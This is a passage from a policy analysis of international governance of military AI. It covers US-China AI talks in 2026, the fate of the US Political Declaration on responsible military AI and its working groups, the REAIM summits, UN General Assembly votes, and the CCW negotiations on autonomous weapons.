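Contacts between the US and Chinese governments increased during 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed at a May summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In September, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both and gave November as the date of the next round. By early December, no reports had emerged that it had taken place.

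The channel's purpose is unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments had not explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each would tell the other. Lonergan points out that the September agreements have no means of verification or enforcement. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The Declaration is similar, but it applies among states that mostly trust each other already.

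The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officers from both sides gathered in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of a working group on preventing crises. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), China's defence ministry described an "in-depth exchange of views" on avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Allen wanted this kind of direct contact. But the ministry's summary does not mention AI, so there is no public evidence that the PLA has now accepted AI as a topic after refusing it twice.

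The most far-reaching claim came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article doesn't mention a military commitment.

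Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. He spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The narrower version would allow a commander to start an operation and then leave autonomous weapons to choose their targets. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

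Both countries have thus been more willing to make broad promises to each other than to sign texts with dozens of other states. Neither signed the declaration at the 2026 REAIM summit. Nuclear weapons may be the most likely subject of a more specific agreement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on questions that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on questions about either alone, even though the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

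## Has the Declaration worked as international governance?

Allen's remark to Horowitz about "diplomatic momentum" and his question about what governments sign up to suggest two reasonable tests of the Declaration, though he did not intend them as criteria. The first is whether states keep joining the Declaration and working on it. The second is whether endorsing it commits a government to anything that would change how its armed forces build and use AI.

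The Declaration was gaining support in January 2024. According to CSIS's transcript of a conversation that month, Horowitz said that the trends in endorsements were "in the right direction" and that officials were working towards a plenary meeting in the first half of the year. People disagreed more about how much an endorsement mattered.

### What governments sign up to

Kahn (2024), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the fullest case for the Declaration in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*. Kahn notes that UN talks had dealt largely with autonomous weapons, while civilian agreements such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 left out military uses. These efforts neglected the software that armed forces use to plan operations, sort intelligence or move supplies, all of which the US Declaration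 covers. Kahn warns that such software may work flawlessly in tests and then fail in the field, where an adversary could mistake the failure for a deliberate act.

Later evidence suggests she was right about the gap. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, received views on autonomous weapons from 73 states in 2024, but only 31 member states responded when he asked about other military uses of AI. In the 2026 SIPRI yearbook, Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin suggest that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole.

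Kahn classes the Declaration as a confidence-building measure and compares it with Cold War precedents, including the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 promise to announce major troop movements in advance. She argues that these worked because each dealt with one part of the same problem and they reinforced one another. Compliance with the Declaration is harder to check than the promise on troop movements, which rivals had some chance of verifying, because an endorsing state need only release whatever information about its military AI it considers appropriate. Kahn accepts that the Declaration is only a starting point and wants a way to measure progress on its principles.

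Supporters also value the Declaration's practical detail. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) contrasts the general aims of the 2023 REAIM summit's Call to Action with the US desire to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail". Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, said in Knight's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023) that the Declaration and a UN vote marked "a pretty significant change in the debate" on autonomous weapons. His comment was about diplomacy and did not show that any army had changed its practice.

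Two years later, Scharre and two colleagues gave a more practical reason to value the Declaration in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025). They wanted the State Department to build on the Declaration by sharing information on how to ensure AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. They wrote that accidents could harm civilians, escalate crises, or turn the public against military AI and so slow its adoption.

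Campaigners for a treaty would not count faster adoption as a benefit. Human Rights Watch and the international coalition Stop Killer Robots want binding rules. In November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Declaration is voluntary, so it cannot meet that demand by itself. According to CSET's summary, Kahn argues that it could offer a practical path towards a binding agreement. She described its contents as "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". But governments often agree most easily to what they already do, and no endorsing state appears to have proposed turning the ten measures into law.

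Lawyers at the summit in The Hague worried about who would be held accountable if a computer program committed a war crime. A professor at Utrecht University, speaking to Courthouse News, questioned whether machines could be held legally accountable at all. The Declaration's introduction partly answers this by saying that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". That keeps responsibility with people, but it does not settle which of them is responsible when a software fault causes a lawful order to result in an unlawful attack.

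The campaigners' second objection is that the Declaration prohibits no weapons. Its drafters intended this. One of its official goals, which Steene and Jenks reproduce, is to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly. The objection would be stronger if the Declaration had drawn governments away from a treaty, but its European endorsers show little sign of that. Austria agreed to lead one of the Declaration's working groups and also sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2025. France and Germany, both early endorsers, joined 40 other states in September 2025 in calling for a move towards negotiations on a new instrument, though their statement left open whether it should be binding.

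The final Declaration dropped the phrase about "appropriate" human judgment that Human Rights Watch had criticised. But six of its ten measures still use "appropriate" or "appropriately", to describe legal steps, oversight, care, judgments, testing and safeguards. Steene and Jenks explain that testing and safeguards should be stricter where failure would do more harm, so a targeting system needs stricter tests than a payroll program. The principle is sensible, but it comes from their commentary, and under the Declaration each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

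In 2025 most states in the UN's CCW talks accepted similar wording, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Palayer and Bruun. Austria and Pakistan then argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States maintained that it is only useful guidance. A binding treaty containing that phrase would leave much of the same uncertainty.

### The plenary and the working groups

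The plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump. Forty-six had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, officials said in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The observers were a good sign of momentum, since they sent delegations despite having made no commitment. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, said it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

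The participants divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, leaving out measure A, the general promise to adopt the principles.

| Working group | Leads | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I, J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation and training (E, F, G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight and unintended bias (B, C, D) |

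The United States offered the most concrete help. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials, took delegates through it and answered their questions. Days later he said that allied countries had welcomed the Pentagon's decision to share so much of its material. Stewart, speaking for the State Department, said the meetings let governments discuss their difficulties with each other. The meetings were closed, which may have made officials more candid but left outsiders little way to judge the results.

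The groups were supposed to work for a year and then report to a second plenary in 2025. None of them appears to have published anything, and there is no public sign that the second plenary took place. Just Security reports that the process "stopped" when the US administration changed in 2025. A UN Web TV listing for an undated event about the Declaration mentions expert exchanges and training for governments but gives no results. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, described the Declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Both had strongly supported the Declaration, so they had little reason to exaggerate its decline.

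There is also no known case of an endorsing government changing its military policy because of the Declaration. Such a change would be hard to spot among NATO members, because they had already made some of the same promises. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure on unintended bias is very similar to an existing NATO principle. The Declaration could have had more effect in countries with less experience of military AI. Kahn mentions Malawi, which endorsed the Declaration and hopes that AI will speed up its digitalisation. If Malawi's army had written the ten measures into its purchasing rules or training courses, that would be better evidence of success than several more endorsements.

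### The change in Washington

In April 2023, Lawfare's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* warned that the Declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. The US government made that effort for the next year and a half and also supported related initiatives.

At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States was among about 60 countries that endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". About 30 countries, including China, did not support it, according to Forces News. The blueprint covered risk assessments, human control, and AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, the last of which the United States had removed from the Declaration a year earlier. In December 2024, the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons.

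A year later, under President Trump, the United States voted against the next resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Burundi and Israel also voted against both. The broader resolution had a modest practical effect, since it mainly arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026.

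According to Just Security, the United States objected that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Palayer and Bruun, discussing the vote on autonomous weapons, attribute the American and Israeli shift partly to the new US administration and partly to geopolitical tension and objections to the text. Two states that had endorsed the Declaration were among the few that opposed even discussing military AI under a UN mandate.

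At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the final document, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The United States and China did not endorse it, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Israel and Russia also refused. The objection to the UN does not explain this result, because REAIM is not a UN process.

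The document was non-binding. The Dawn news report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* notes that it emphasised robust testing and personnel training, both of which the United States had promoted in its own Declaration. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Horowitz and Kahn put more weight on politics, arguing that Trump's treatment of NATO allies has made governments less willing to commit to statements that the great powers might oppose. A Beijing Daily reporter quoted by Geopolitechs attributed the American refusal to fear of "binding" rules that would slow deployment, but the summit had not proposed any binding rules.

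The Trump administration appears neither to have withdrawn the US endorsement of the Declaration nor to have publicly reaffirmed it, so the United States formally remains an endorsing state. Because the Declaration imposes no legal duty, the administration could stop convening meetings without announcing a withdrawal, and that seems to be what it did. By November 2025, Scharre and his colleagues were urging Washington to pick up "the baton" again. Canada, Portugal, Bahrain and Austria could have kept their working groups going without the United States, but there is no public evidence that they did.

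The effort to persuade dozens of governments to adopt American practices has lapsed, but the administration's talks with China show that it is still interested in some promises about military AI. It also continued to take part in the CCW discussions in 2025, where it gave initial support to a compromise on whether they should cover weapons without lethal effects.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. Russia, China and the United States all take part, and the treaty's members can adopt binding protocols. But the talks deal only with weapons, and every decision requires consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement.

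In 2024 an expert group began a three-year mandate to draft the elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it should be binding. Support grew for prohibiting weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and restricting the rest. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that creates no legal duties. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and says both countries weakened it. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports binding rules.

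The treaty's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and Løvold reports that a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Supporters gave up the word "protocol", and early on 21 November the drafters replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, leaving the instrument's legal status open.

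Accounts differ on how much the United States was responsible for this. Løvold holds both governments responsible, as does CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports advocacy groups' complaints of obstruction "largely by Russia", but adds that the United States also wants more freedom to act. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

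Dozens of states endorsed the Declaration within nine months, partly because its opponents could not block it, whereas the CCW took more than ten years to agree to work on an instrument. But the CCW talks have survived changes of government in Washington, and their members now have a 2028 deadline. The Declaration's meetings relied on American leadership and appear to have ended without it.

The two efforts may also compete for attention. Guterres's 2025 report on military AI listed the Declaration among state-led initiatives, but also recorded the view that such initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment efforts and undermine more inclusive talks. The Declaration's drafters anticipated this concern, and its closing pledges are "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. In 2024 Stewart described a division of labour that made sense while the United States supported all three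 forums: the UN brought all countries together, REAIM included campaigners and other outsiders, and the Declaration let governments talk in private.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Palayer and Bruun had already mentioned two precedents, the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the UN. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably lack all three, including Russia and China, whose absence from the Declaration Allen noted.
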